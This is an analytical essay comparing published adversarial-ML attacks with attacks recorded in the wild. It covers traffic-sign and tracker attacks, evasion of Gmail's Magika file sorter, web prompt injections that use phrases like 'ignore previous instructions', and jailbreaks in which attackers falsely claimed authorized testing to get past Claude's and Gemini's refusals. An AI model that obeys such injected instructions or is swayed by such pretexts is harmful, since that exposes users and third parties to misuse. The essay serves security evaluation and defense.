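| 30% | 0.0006% | 97% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

An attack that hides an object fails on most drives even if it works 90% of the time, but one that fakes an object usually fails at any given moment and still almost always succeeds eventually.

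In practice, the success rate changes with distance. The team therefore divides the approach to the sign into $n$ stretches and measures the attack's success rate $f_i$ in each one. Its two metrics, for hiding attacks (SysHA) and for appearing attacks, which fake a sign (SysAA), are

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - f_i)^{m/n}, \qquad m = \frac{d}{vt}.$$

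Here $d$ is the distance from which the model can detect the sign, $v$ is the car's speed, and $t$ is the shortest time the sign must be detected for the car's system to store it.

The team applied these metrics to attackers with full knowledge of the model. RP2 worked in 56.8% of frames on average, but in only 10.0% of those taken 5 to 10 meters from the sign. The low rate at that range helps explain why its system-level success rate was 6.6%. FTE's success rate fell from 47.5% of frames to 5.2% at the system level, and SIB's fell from 87.1% to 45.1%.

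SIB's hiding version was about three times as successful as its faking version when the team counted frames, but the order also reversed at the system level, where faking succeeded 87.6% of the time and hiding 45.1%. Another technique raised the share of frames in which RP2 could fake a sign from under 70% to over 80%, but RP2's system-level success rate only rose from 98.2% to 100%.

The new metrics also depend on an uncertain value, $t$, the shortest glimpse that is long enough for a car. The team knew only that one second was enough for three of the cars, so it averaged over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second. For RP2 at 30 mph over a distance of 30 meters, the formula gives about 15% if $t$ is one second and about 2% if it is half a second.

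### Where independence fails

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success at one moment is independent of success at the next. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a way to argue that a self-driving car's perception is safe, explains when this assumption is reasonable. If rain causes a car to misjudge another vehicle's position, the errors in successive frames can be independent, but errors caused by that vehicle's reflective surface will recur because the surface is still there.

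A printed attack also remains in place from one frame to the next, so its successes may be correlated. If they were perfectly correlated, hiding and faking would each succeed with probability $p$, the success rate at a single moment. For ten moments and a 90% success rate at each, hiding would work between 35% and 90% of the time, as long as success at one moment doesn't make success at another less likely. Faking is never harder than hiding at the same success rates, however strong the correlation, because an attack that works at every moment also works at one.

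Results do tend to repeat from one drive to the next. Each of the 30 combinations on the parking roof either worked all three times or failed all three times. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, found the same consistency when they altered speed limit signs to make a production car read a different limit. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen and printed some of those that most reliably fooled a second classifier. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and these did so on almost every lap. That 40% includes signs that made the car's recognition system freeze for about a minute.

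This also shows that such attacks can work on products. The 40% applies only to signs that had passed the screening, but a real attacker could screen signs too.

Results vary more within a single approach. Evtimov and colleagues found that physical attacks on video systems came close to their goal in some frames and failed completely in others. Partial correlation between frames therefore seems more realistic than full correlation or none.

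Some recent work accounts for this. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) corrects its statistics for the correlation between frames from the same drive and measures the longest unbroken run of successes. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still reports the share of frames where the attack succeeds, between 64.7% and 79.4% for attacks transferred to another model, and calls this operationally severe. That may be right, but it depends on what the car does with those frames.

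Storing signs in memory can't explain all the results from the parking roof. The car that did not store signs resisted all six attacks against it, and both successful attacks were against a car that did. Some of the signs may not have fooled the cars' unknown models.

### Attackers who plan for the whole system

Whether a fake sign needs to succeed only once depends on the attacker's goal. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made posters that look like street art or advertising but that a car detects as traffic signs (*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). On two commercial vehicles, the fake sign appeared on the display in 97% of drives, as expected if one detection at any moment is enough.

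They then simulated attacks meant to make a car stop unnecessarily. Their poster succeeded in all ten runs, while older fake signs never did. The car recognized the older signs only at short range, too late to affect its driving. One detection may be enough to make a sign appear on the dashboard display, but an attacker needs that detection to come early to make the car brake.

Other parts of a system can also give attackers new opportunities. Driving software tracks objects across frames so that one missed detection doesn't make a car ahead vanish. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, calculated that erasing an object from a typical tracker takes 60 consecutive fooled frames, or two seconds of video. If frames were independent, even an attack that worked in 98% of them would manage this only

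$$0.98^{60} \approx 30\%$$

of the time.

An attacker can mislead an object tracker much more easily by briefly making the detector report an object slightly to one side, instead of only erasing it. The tracker estimates that the object is moving that way and keeps following the false path after the attack ends. Meanwhile, the real object has to be detected in several more frames before the system tracks it again. In tests on recorded driving video, this worked nearly 100% of the time with three attacked frames, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only erased the object.

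### When the model is right and the attacker still wins

Model-level tests can also underestimate an attacker, because a test that counts only the model's errors misses attacks that succeed without causing any. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the software that resizes images before they reach a model. Shrinking the image turns it into a different picture, which the model then labels correctly. In another attack, researchers projected flat "phantom" figures in front of cars. The cars stopped, as their developers intended them to do for anything shaped like a person. An attacker can also knock over a stop sign, which leaves no sign in view for the model to misclassify.

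At Microsoft, Evtimov and colleagues often found the weakness in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next received data it was not designed to handle. Making each model more accurate did not fix such errors.

An attacker could get around Gmail's main malware scanner without fooling it. Gmail first checks attachments for known malware, then identifies each file's type, partly with a small model called Magika, and sends the file to a specialized scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) altered malicious files so that Magika would mistake their type and Gmail would send them to the wrong scanner. Google had published the same version of Magika that Gmail used, so the researchers could compute the changes with full knowledge of the model. Changing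 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time, and the files still worked.

Here, computing gradients helped, because the file sorter was easier to fool than the specialized scanner. But the 90% figure applies only to the model. When the team tried the attack on Gmail itself, they also faced other defenses, which blocked files with an .exe extension and sent those with a .pdf extension directly to the PDF scanner. The team therefore started with a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs had missed, removed its extension and altered it to fool older file identification tools as well. Gmail delivered it to a second account the team controlled. The file opened normally on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the attacker might have to persuade the victim to restore the extension.

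One successful delivery proves that the whole attack is possible, but doesn't show how often it would work. Google has since deployed a stronger version of Magika, its file sorter. A well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes can fool the new version 20% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how much malware reaches people's inboxes.

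## Published attacks compared with attacks recorded in the wild

The fourth warning sign is a large difference between the attacks that researchers show are possible, such as the one on Gmail, and the attacks recorded in the wild, which show what attackers choose to do for their own ends.

To establish that published attacks differ from those recorded in the wild, an evaluator has to compare whole collections, describing every attack in the same terms and counting how often each kind appears. A few striking examples aren't enough, because there are so many papers and incidents that anyone can find a pair that doesn't match.

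### Coding attacks by the four elements

Those terms can be the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The table codes two attacks on face recognition. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) includes both in its review of "real-world" cases. Researchers published the first, and criminals used the second to steal $77 million from a government tax office in China.

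| Element | Patterned sticker on a hat | Tax office fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Avoid recognition | Pass as someone else and submit invoices |
| Knowledge | The recognition model (the sticker works much less well on others) | Very little about the model |
| Capabilities | Print a pattern and wear it | Steal people's photos and animate them |
| Strategy | Compute a pattern that misleads the model | Use deepfakes that respond like a live person |

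After coding every attack this way, the evaluator takes one element at a time and works out what share of attacks falls into each category $k$. If $p_k$ is the share among published attacks and $q_k$ the share among recorded ones, a standard measure of the gap is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

$D$ is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. A value of 0.3 means 30% of the published attacks would have to move to another category for the distributions to match. Calculating $D$ separately for each element is better, since a threat model can be right about attackers' goals but wrong about their knowledge.

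The labels that papers give attackers are a poor basis for coding attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers use "white-box" for attackers who know quite different things. Co and colleagues' definition includes knowledge of the training data. Shan and colleagues' definition does not, and Hui and colleagues call an attacker without that knowledge "gray-box". Coders should instead record whether the attacker knows the model's weights, its training data and the rest of the product.

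Incident records have the opposite problem, as they often omit what the attacker knew. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) coded reports in the AI Incident Database by goal, knowledge and how specific the attack was. One report, about an app called Tek Fog that reportedly hijacked trending topics in India to spread propaganda, had no detail on the attackers' knowledge. "Unknown" needs its own category, because coding it as "black-box" would make recorded attackers look more ignorant than they may have been. Tek Fog's place in the collection is also doubtful, because the app reportedly used AI against social networks rather than attacking an AI system, and The Wire, the news site that published the story, took it offline for review in October 2022.

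### What 88 papers studied

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 research papers from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 72% were about attacks and the rest were about defenses. Evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to a finished model, was considered in 52% of the papers, and 89% studied only neural networks.

The strongest sign of a mismatch is what the researchers attacked. Experiments in 63% of the papers used images, while only 5% of the papers dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where defenders face real attackers every day. Only 20% of the papers included experiments on a real machine learning system.

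The 63% figure, though, describes the data, not the product under attack. The commercial phishing detector discussed earlier is made up of image classifiers, so a paper on images could apply to it. Classifying papers only by data type would therefore overstate the mismatch. The low share of papers that tested real systems is stronger evidence of a mismatch.

The sample came from four leading security conferences, whose reviewers expect papers to describe an attacker. Papers at machine learning conferences, where much of the work on image classifiers appears, may well be further from practice. The review ends a year before ChatGPT's release, so its percentages don't cover research on jailbreaks or prompt injection.

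To look for attacks recorded in the wild, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports. "Evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a journalist writing about a fraud would rarely use either term.

### What outsiders can reach

Even without good incident records, researchers can check whether attackers would have the access that papers assume. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build or run AI systems at work what someone outside the company could see or change. They compared the answers with the requirements of the six most studied attacks and found that each attack was possible against some of the systems.

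How often it was possible varied widely. The table shows five of the six, with evasion split by what the attacker knows.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Respondents whose systems allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Access to the training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | The same, plus the ability to submit inputs later | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | The model itself and the ability to submit inputs | 4.1% |
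| Black-box evasion | The ability to submit inputs and see outputs | 34.6% |
| Model stealing (copying a model by querying it) | The same | 35.3% |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | The same | 37.3% |

The white-box attacker assumed in many papers on image defenses could therefore attack about one system in 25, so a success rate from a white-box test doesn't describe what most outsiders could do.

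The figures for poisoning and backdoors are probably too low, because they count only direct access to the final training data. An attacker can also tamper with a public source before a company collects data from it. Only 47.1% of respondents who kept their training data closed used no public data.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that papers often assume too powerful an attacker. They cite an earlier survey of 16 poisoning papers. Thirteen assumed the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. At most about 11% of respondents drew between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources. More respondents drew a larger share, but an attacker would rarely control everything a company collects from the public web.

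Their argument about black-box evasion is less convincing. It compares how many queries published attacks need with how many queries respondents' systems allow.

| Queries | Published attacks that need this many | Respondents who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 15.6% |

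The other 19.1% of respondents did not answer. The mismatch is less serious than a row-by-row reading suggests, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 5,000. Eight of the 11 attacks fall in a range that hardly any system uses as its limit, but 24.1% of all respondents, more than half of the 44.4% who allow any queries, allow over 1,000, which is enough for ten of the 11 attacks. The papers' query assumptions are too high mainly for the 15.5% whose systems allow fewer than 100 queries, and for the systems that take no queries at all.

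So the measure $D$ can be misleading when one distribution describes what attacks need and the other describes what systems permit. It is better to calculate, for each attack, the share of systems that permit at least what that attack needs.

Nearly half of respondents (48.1%) took a model from another organization and trained it further on their own data, which lets an attacker plant a backdoor before the company receives the model. Research gave this situation too little attention, with only 12 of 32 papers on backdoors studying it.

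The survey shows opportunities for attack, and attackers don't take all of them. Grosse and colleagues also recruited participants through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online groups, so the percentages may not hold for the industry as a whole. They ran the survey between April and July 2023 and left out anyone who worked only with tools like ChatGPT, so the results are a poor guide to today's chatbots and agents.

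### Eight "real-world" cases

Collections of recorded attacks can contain many research demonstrations. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of ways to attack AI systems, is the usual place to look for real cases. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) says that ATLAS draws on both real incidents and demonstrations by red teams. An evaluator who treated every ATLAS case as an attack recorded in the wild would therefore be comparing published attacks partly with other research.

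To examine how large this problem is, Raff and colleagues started with the ATLAS case studies and added some well-known papers that described their attacks as practical, arriving at eight cases. They counted an attack as real only if it took place outside academia, against an organization that didn't want it, and with malicious intent. Based on their notes on each case, the eight divide as follows.

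| Case | Origin |
|---|---|
| A patterned sticker on a hat that defeats face recognition | Academic work |
| Copying a translation service's model | Academic work |
| Sounds that fool a system for recognizing speakers | Academic work |
| Getting malware past Cylance, an antivirus product | Outside researchers' disclosure |
| Getting spam past a Proofpoint filter | Outside researchers' disclosure |
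| A face recognition company's exposed code and training data | Outside researchers' disclosure |
| The Chinese tax office fraud | Actual event |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | Actual event |

Only two of the eight describe something that happened outside research, and neither resembles the small, computed perturbation in the standard rules. The tax fraud relied on stolen photographs and deepfakes. In the search case, Google presented evidence in 2011 that Bing was copying its results. Microsoft denied this, and Raff and colleagues note that the alleged copying needed no machine learning.

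Disclosures of product flaws deserve more weight than academic demonstrations. Anybody could buy Cylance's antivirus software, take it apart and learn which strings of text made it trust a file, and malware writers have an obvious reason to. If a company fixes a flaw after a disclosure, the disclosure may be why no criminal ever used the flaw.

The selection also limits what the eight cases can show. Raff and colleagues left out attacks that people carried out without an algorithm, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist messages in 2016. A comparison between research and practice needs to count crude attacks like these. They also dropped cases with no documentation outside ATLAS. The two-in-eight figure is therefore a reason to check the origin of every case in a catalog, but not an estimate of how many attacks are real.

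ATLAS also has gaps. After removing duplicates, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* found 12 attacks in the AI Incident Database that ATLAS did not include. One of the 12 was Tek Fog, so these additions need checking too.

### Prompt injections on the public web

Researchers have now recorded thousands of indirect prompt injections. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and then checked the matches, because many came from articles and tutorials about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per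 million. Data from two services that scan internet servers brought the total to 15,387.

Prompt injection benchmarks usually assume that an outsider plants text in content someone else controls. On the web, most injections came from the sites' own operators, but the size of that majority depends on what is counted. The table covers the Common Crawl cases.

| Who placed the injection | Injections | Hosts |
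|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 179 (63%) |
| A contributor, such as an employer posting a job | 2,124 (17.6%) | 25 (9%) |
| A user, such as someone leaving a comment | 220 (1.8%) | 81 (28%) |

An operator can put the same injection on thousands of pages by adding one line to a server's settings, which inflates the first column. Counting hosts instead of pages raises the users' share from 1.8% to 28%. The distance $D$ between the two columns is 0.27, even though both describe the same injections. The choice of unit alone could therefore account for a gap of that size between published and recorded attacks.

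Counting hosts can also mislead. A job site is one host even if hundreds of employers have planted text in their listings. Conversely, one template, which tells a model to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts in the full collection. Almost the same number, 1,017, deliver an injection through a header called X-LLM. (Headers are information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display.) The close match suggests that one company or piece of software may be responsible for about half of the hosts.

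The goals of attacks recorded in the wild differ from those in benchmarks even more than the attackers do. Some injections had more than one purpose, so the figures for each purpose add up to more than the totals of 15,387 injections and 2,042 hosts.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted material from AI systems | 4,093 | 1,795 |
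| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Only 13 injections, fewer than one in 1,000, tried to steal data, and nine of those only asked the model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. In the agent benchmark InjecAgent, the attacker tries to steal the user's private data in about half of the cases and to do direct harm, such as making an unauthorized payment, in the rest.

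Much of the disruption that Khodayari and colleagues class as offensive may be self-defense. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 had disruptive injections and 1,795 had protective ones, so at least 1,617 had both. A site owner who doesn't want AI companies to collect a page could reasonably try to make the model that reads it produce nonsense. That owner doesn't fit the usual threat model, in which the person planting instructions wants to harm the AI system's user. But a user whose assistant returns random numbers is still worse off.

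### How well the recorded injections work

The injections in the wild are also repetitive, with 54 templates covering 95% of them. Of the Common Crawl pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. People who leave the same text in place for a year are probably not adjusting it to get past new defenses, which is what researchers do when they design adaptive attacks.

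Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 distinct injections by asking 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, from plain text to the server's full response, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models read plain text. The closed-source models followed the injected instruction in 5 of 800 runs.

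Adaptive attacks, by comparison, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the language model defenses that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested. The tasks and models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is too wide to use either figure as an estimate of the other. A company should test with recorded injections to learn how today's web pages will affect its product, and with adaptive attacks to learn what a determined attacker could do.

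The 8% peak is uncertain, partly because it comes from three small models, which followed the injection in 24 of 300 runs. It may also understate how often the models complied with injections they read, because any sampled prompts in headers would have been missing from the plain text. The rates for some other formats are low partly because long pages exceeded some models' input limits and a quarter of the runs with the server's full response ended in an error. The test also covered only summarizing, so it doesn't show what would happen with an agent that can send email or delete files.

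### What a phrase search can find

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections were direct overrides, which tell the model to drop its task and do something else. They take this as a sign that attackers rarely use subtle persuasion. But they searched for known phrases, many of which were overrides. A page that described a mediocre product as the experts' choice, in words aimed at an AI shopping assistant, would not have matched.

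A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the search was $r$ times as likely to find an override as to find any other injection. The search found 99 overrides for every other injection, so the true ratio is $99/r$ to 1, and the true share of overrides is

$$\frac{99}{99 + r}.$$

If $r$ is 10, overrides make up 91% of all injections. If it is 50, they make up 66%, and if it is 99, exactly half. Nobody has measured $r$. Researchers could estimate it by collecting text that web pages hide from human readers, whatever its wording, picking out the injections by hand, and counting how many the phrase list would have caught. This would cover a large part of the problem, since 87% of the injections in the study were invisible to readers.

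The phrase list is less likely to explain the rarity of data theft, because it included phrases for extracting a model's hidden context, the plainest form of theft. A better explanation is that most theft attempts are outside the data searched. An attacker who wants a particular company's files has little reason to put instructions on a public page and wait for the company's AI assistant to visit. Sending an email or sharing a document would make more sense, and no web crawl collects those. Common Crawl also misses most pages that require a login, and an attacker can show an injection only to AI agents and serve everyone else, including crawlers, a harmless page.

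Google published a similar scan in April 2026, *AI threats in the wild*, and reached similar conclusions. Its researchers found mostly pranks and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away, and a few crude attempts at data theft. Neither study lists stealing money as a purpose. But both teams searched Common Crawl for known phrases, so both studies can miss the same attacks, and their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used different methods.

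Google repeated its scan, and the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the increase could be from 1,000 cases to 1,320 or from 25 to 33.

Security companies can detect some attacks that crawls miss. *Fooling AI Agents*, a 2026 report by Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, draws on the company's own monitoring of internet traffic. Khodayari and colleagues note that it describes injections that were obfuscated or changed dynamically, which a search of archived pages for fixed phrases could easily miss. The report doesn't estimate how common these injections are.

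Together, these studies give some confidence that the people who put plain-text injections on public web pages are mostly site owners with goals other than data theft. The studies do not show what attackers send to private inboxes, which is the setting many benchmarks describe.

### Jailbreaks by people and by machines

AI companies hold the logs of their own products, so they can see attacks that no crawl would find. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to break into other organizations' computers. The group claimed to work for a security company doing authorized tests, and split the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Google described a similar pretext that month. After Gemini refused a user's request, the user claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest.

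These attackers had a concrete goal and ordinary user access, and their strategy was to lie. Published jailbreak research includes such pretexts, but researchers have also put great effort into algorithms that search for effective text strings.

Threat reports are poor evidence of how common each strategy is, because they cover only misuse that companies detected and chose to publish. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and attacks it on their own computer leaves no logs with any company. A false cover story is also easy for an investigator to recognize and explain. The reports do show that capable attackers have successfully used plain deception against leading products.

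Automated search seems to be catching up with people at writing jailbreaks. Early automated searches did badly against chatbots that ordinary users could jailbreak. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested language model defenses in 2025, they also ran a prize contest whose 500-plus entrants collectively got past every defense. That comparison favors people, because a defense counted as beaten if any one entrant got past it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Most came from human experts, but the strongest was automated. An evaluator who categorized attackers' strategies in 2023 and concluded that automated search could be ignored would need to repeat the analysis.

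## Why a mismatch can be a false alarm

A gap between published and recorded attacks doesn't always mean that the threat model is wrong. The assumed attackers may be staying away for now, or they may be attacking without anyone noticing. Suppose they make $N$ attempts of the assumed kind in a year, defenders recognize a fraction $d$ of these, and someone reports a fraction $r$ of the recognized ones. The expected number of records is then

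$$R = N\,d\,r.$$

When a threat model is mismatched, $N$ is small because attackers have no use for the attack. But $N$ can also be small because a defense deters attackers, they have an easier route, or they lack the skill. If $d$ or $r$ is small, there may be few records even when there are many attacks.

### Why attackers might be holding back

Deterrence could plausibly explain why some attacks on chatbots are missing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that experts and algorithms can still consistently get past the safeguards of leading models, but that developers have greatly increased the effort this takes. The extra effort may put off casual attackers. If deterrence is the reason an attack is missing, the attack should still occur against similar products that lack the defense. Attacks that make small changes to images don't fit this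 pattern. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies that Raff and colleagues cite, only six were ready to assign staff to making models robust. Most products had no defense that could deter these attacks, but the attacks were still missing.

Attackers may also have an easier route. In a 2020 contest described by Apruzzese and colleagues, entrants had to get 50 malicious programs past a group of malware detectors. The best detector stopped 77% of all the malware submitted, but the winners beat every detector by hiding each program inside another one, which didn't require gradients.

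An evaluator can test this explanation by looking at what attackers do after defenders close the easier route. If they turn to the assumed attack, the threat model was early rather than wrong. If they find another crude method or give up, the mismatch is real. Some attacks would stay unused whatever defenders closed. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. This occasionally opens a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth.

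The third possibility is that attackers aren't yet able to carry out the attack. In that case it should appear soon after tools make it easier, probably first among attackers with the most money and skill. People who give this explanation should say when they expect the attack, because otherwise they can't be proved wrong. For example, the consulting firm Gartner predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues found little sign of this when they searched for incidents in August 2022. Free code for attacking image classifiers had been available for years by then, so a lack of tools doesn't explain much.

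### Attacks that leave no record

Defenders can measure how often they recognize an attack by having a red team send known examples through the live system without telling the analysts. The lower that rate, the weaker the evidence from finding no attacks. Suppose analysts examine $n$ incidents and find none of the kind the threat model assumes. If these attacks make up a share $q$ of incidents and analysts recognize a fraction $d$ of them, the chance of finding none is $(1 - qd)^n$, which falls below 5% once $qd$ exceeds about $3/n$. With 1,000 incidents and perfect recognition, the attack's share is probably below 0.3%. If analysts recognize only one case in ten, the share could be as high as 3%, and if they recognize one in 100, it could be 30%.

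Underreporting can be detected by comparing public records with sources that don't depend on a victim's decision to go public, such as a company's own logs. If the assumed attack is common in the logs but rare in public records, underreporting explains the mismatch. For phishing, the commercial detector's private logs also contained blurred and missing logos, which counts against this explanation. Confidential surveys are another possible source, but they can overstate the problem. IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness*, an interview with a Microsoft security researcher, discusses his argument that dubious survey methods have inflated estimates of the money lost to cybercrime.

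### Optimization or guesswork

Even with the evasive input in hand, defenders usually can't tell how the attacker made it. A phisher may blur a logo because that worked last year, or because a program tried thousands of changes and blurring scored best. Let $O$ stand for optimization, $G$ for guesswork and $x$ for the input. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(O \mid x)}{P(G \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid O)}{P(x \mid G)} \times \frac{P(O)}{P(G)}.$$

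If both methods are about equally likely to produce a blurred logo, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, so seeing the logo barely changes the odds.

Apruzzese and colleagues say that the only way to be certain whether an attacker used gradients would be to ask the attacker. They call this a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to supply. They still think the phishers in their sample probably didn't use gradients, because simple methods work and take less computation. That judgment is sensible, but it assumes that attackers prefer simple methods, so the same phishing pages can't also be independent evidence of that preference.

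Few people would type the gibberish that many jailbreak algorithms produce, so gibberish in an input suggests that an algorithm wrote it. However, an attacker can make an algorithm search for more natural text. Thousands of nearly identical queries in the server logs would also suggest an automated search, but an attacker who has a copy of the model can run the search on their own hardware and send only the finished input.

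The origin may not matter to a defender who only wants to catch blurred logos. It matters more for predicting the next attack, because an attacker with an optimizer can run it again after the defender fixes the problem.

### The case for assuming the worst

Security engineers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The principle goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Designs leak when employees leave, when attackers take a product apart or when a company publishes its code. Engineers can usually replace a leaked key quickly, but a leaked design can take years to replace.

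Attackers also adapt. Incident records show how they responded to past defenses, so a company that blocks only the crude attacks it has seen gives them a reason to develop better ones. Spammers adapted this way when they moved their messages into images. Cars stay on the road for more than a decade, so their designers have to consider attackers with better tools than today's. A defense that withstands an attacker with every advantage also withstands attackers with fewer, so the defender doesn't have to guess which ones will come.

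Reviewers of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues thought it reasonable to design a defense for attackers who can only send queries, but not to rely on one that works only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing.

Kerckhoffs's attacker knows everything except the key, while the white-box attacker in machine learning knows everything, including the model's weights. A company could keep the weights secret, as it would a key, and the Gmail malware study tested how well this works.

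### Gmail's file sorter

The study by Nasr and colleagues is the best counterexample to the view that academic attacks don't work on products. The team confirmed that Gmail used the public version of Magika by sending samples through Gmail and comparing the results. Anyone could therefore get white-box access, which was rare in the practitioner survey discussed earlier.

Magika reads at most 1,536 bytes of a file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. When the team ignored whether the file would still open, changing five bytes made the model misclassify it about 90% of the time. A real attacker needs a working file, so the team then changed only bytes that the file format leaves free, such as comments in a PDF. This raised the number to 13 bytes across seven common formats. The count is useful for comparing defenses, but it isn't a realistic limit, because nobody inspects an attachment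 byte by byte and an attacker could change 1,000.

The team then looked at what Gmail would gain by keeping its weights secret. An attacker who trained a single substitute model on similar data could fool the hidden model 35% of the time by changing ten bytes, compared with 90% for an attacker who had the real weights. Training more substitutes brought the success rate close to that of an attack using the real weights. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weak protection, because an attacker can train models that share many of the same weaknesses.

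Google's deployed defense adds a real key. Before the model reads a file, Gmail scrambles the bytes with one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally uses at least ten. The team tested this against an attacker who knew the method and had trained 512 substitute models with other keys. That attacker succeeded only 20% of the time with 50 bytes. Someone who learned the key or could send a very large number of queries might do better. The team's stated aim was to stop the file sorter from being the weakest part of Gmail's defenses, not to solve adversarial examples.

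The study doesn't show that criminals use gradients. The researchers worked at Google and Google DeepMind and had Gmail's permission. They write in their paper that there are very few cases of real attackers using gradients to harm a production system.

Other academic attacks have worked on products, including some of the altered traffic signs described earlier. Apruzzese and colleagues cite one that made Google Translate mistranslate text by changing particular characters, and another on commercial speech recognition systems by researchers who knew nothing about the systems and couldn't query them. The speech recognition attack relied on expertise in audio instead of the target's gradients, so an academic attack can work on a product without confirming the white-box threat model.

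### The case for counting the cost

Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that an observation can show that a system is insecure, but none can show that it is secure. Nobody can therefore show that a defense was unnecessary, so the worst-case argument can only lengthen the list of required defenses.

Defenders have limited budgets, and most attackers have to make a profit. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) accepts that defending against every possible attack suits high-assurance settings, where failure is intolerable. He argues that this approach makes no sense for crime against two billion internet users, because criminals can use only techniques that are profitable on average and work at scale.

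Raff and colleagues turn this into a calculation. Suppose a company's ordinary model has accuracy $A$, a robust version would be less accurate by $z$, and a share $p$ of all inputs are attacks. An error on an attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary error. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs, which is generous to the robust model. Ignoring training costs, the company breaks even when

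$$z = \frac{k\,p\,A}{1 - p + k\,p}.$$

If the two kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to $z = pA$. For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy, the formula gives the largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, that would be worth accepting:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack errors cost 10 times as much | Attack errors cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
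| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |

We can apply the same formula to Gmail. Before settling on the cipher, Nasr and colleagues tried training Magika on attacked files. Training against ten-byte changes lowered its accuracy on normal files from 99% to 97%. If a missed attack and an ordinary mistake were equally harmful, that loss would be worth accepting only if more than 2% of attachments were attacks of this kind. If a missed attack were 100 times as harmful, one attack in about 5,000 attachments would be enough. Robust models are even less attractive because, according to Raff and colleagues, they can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation to train.

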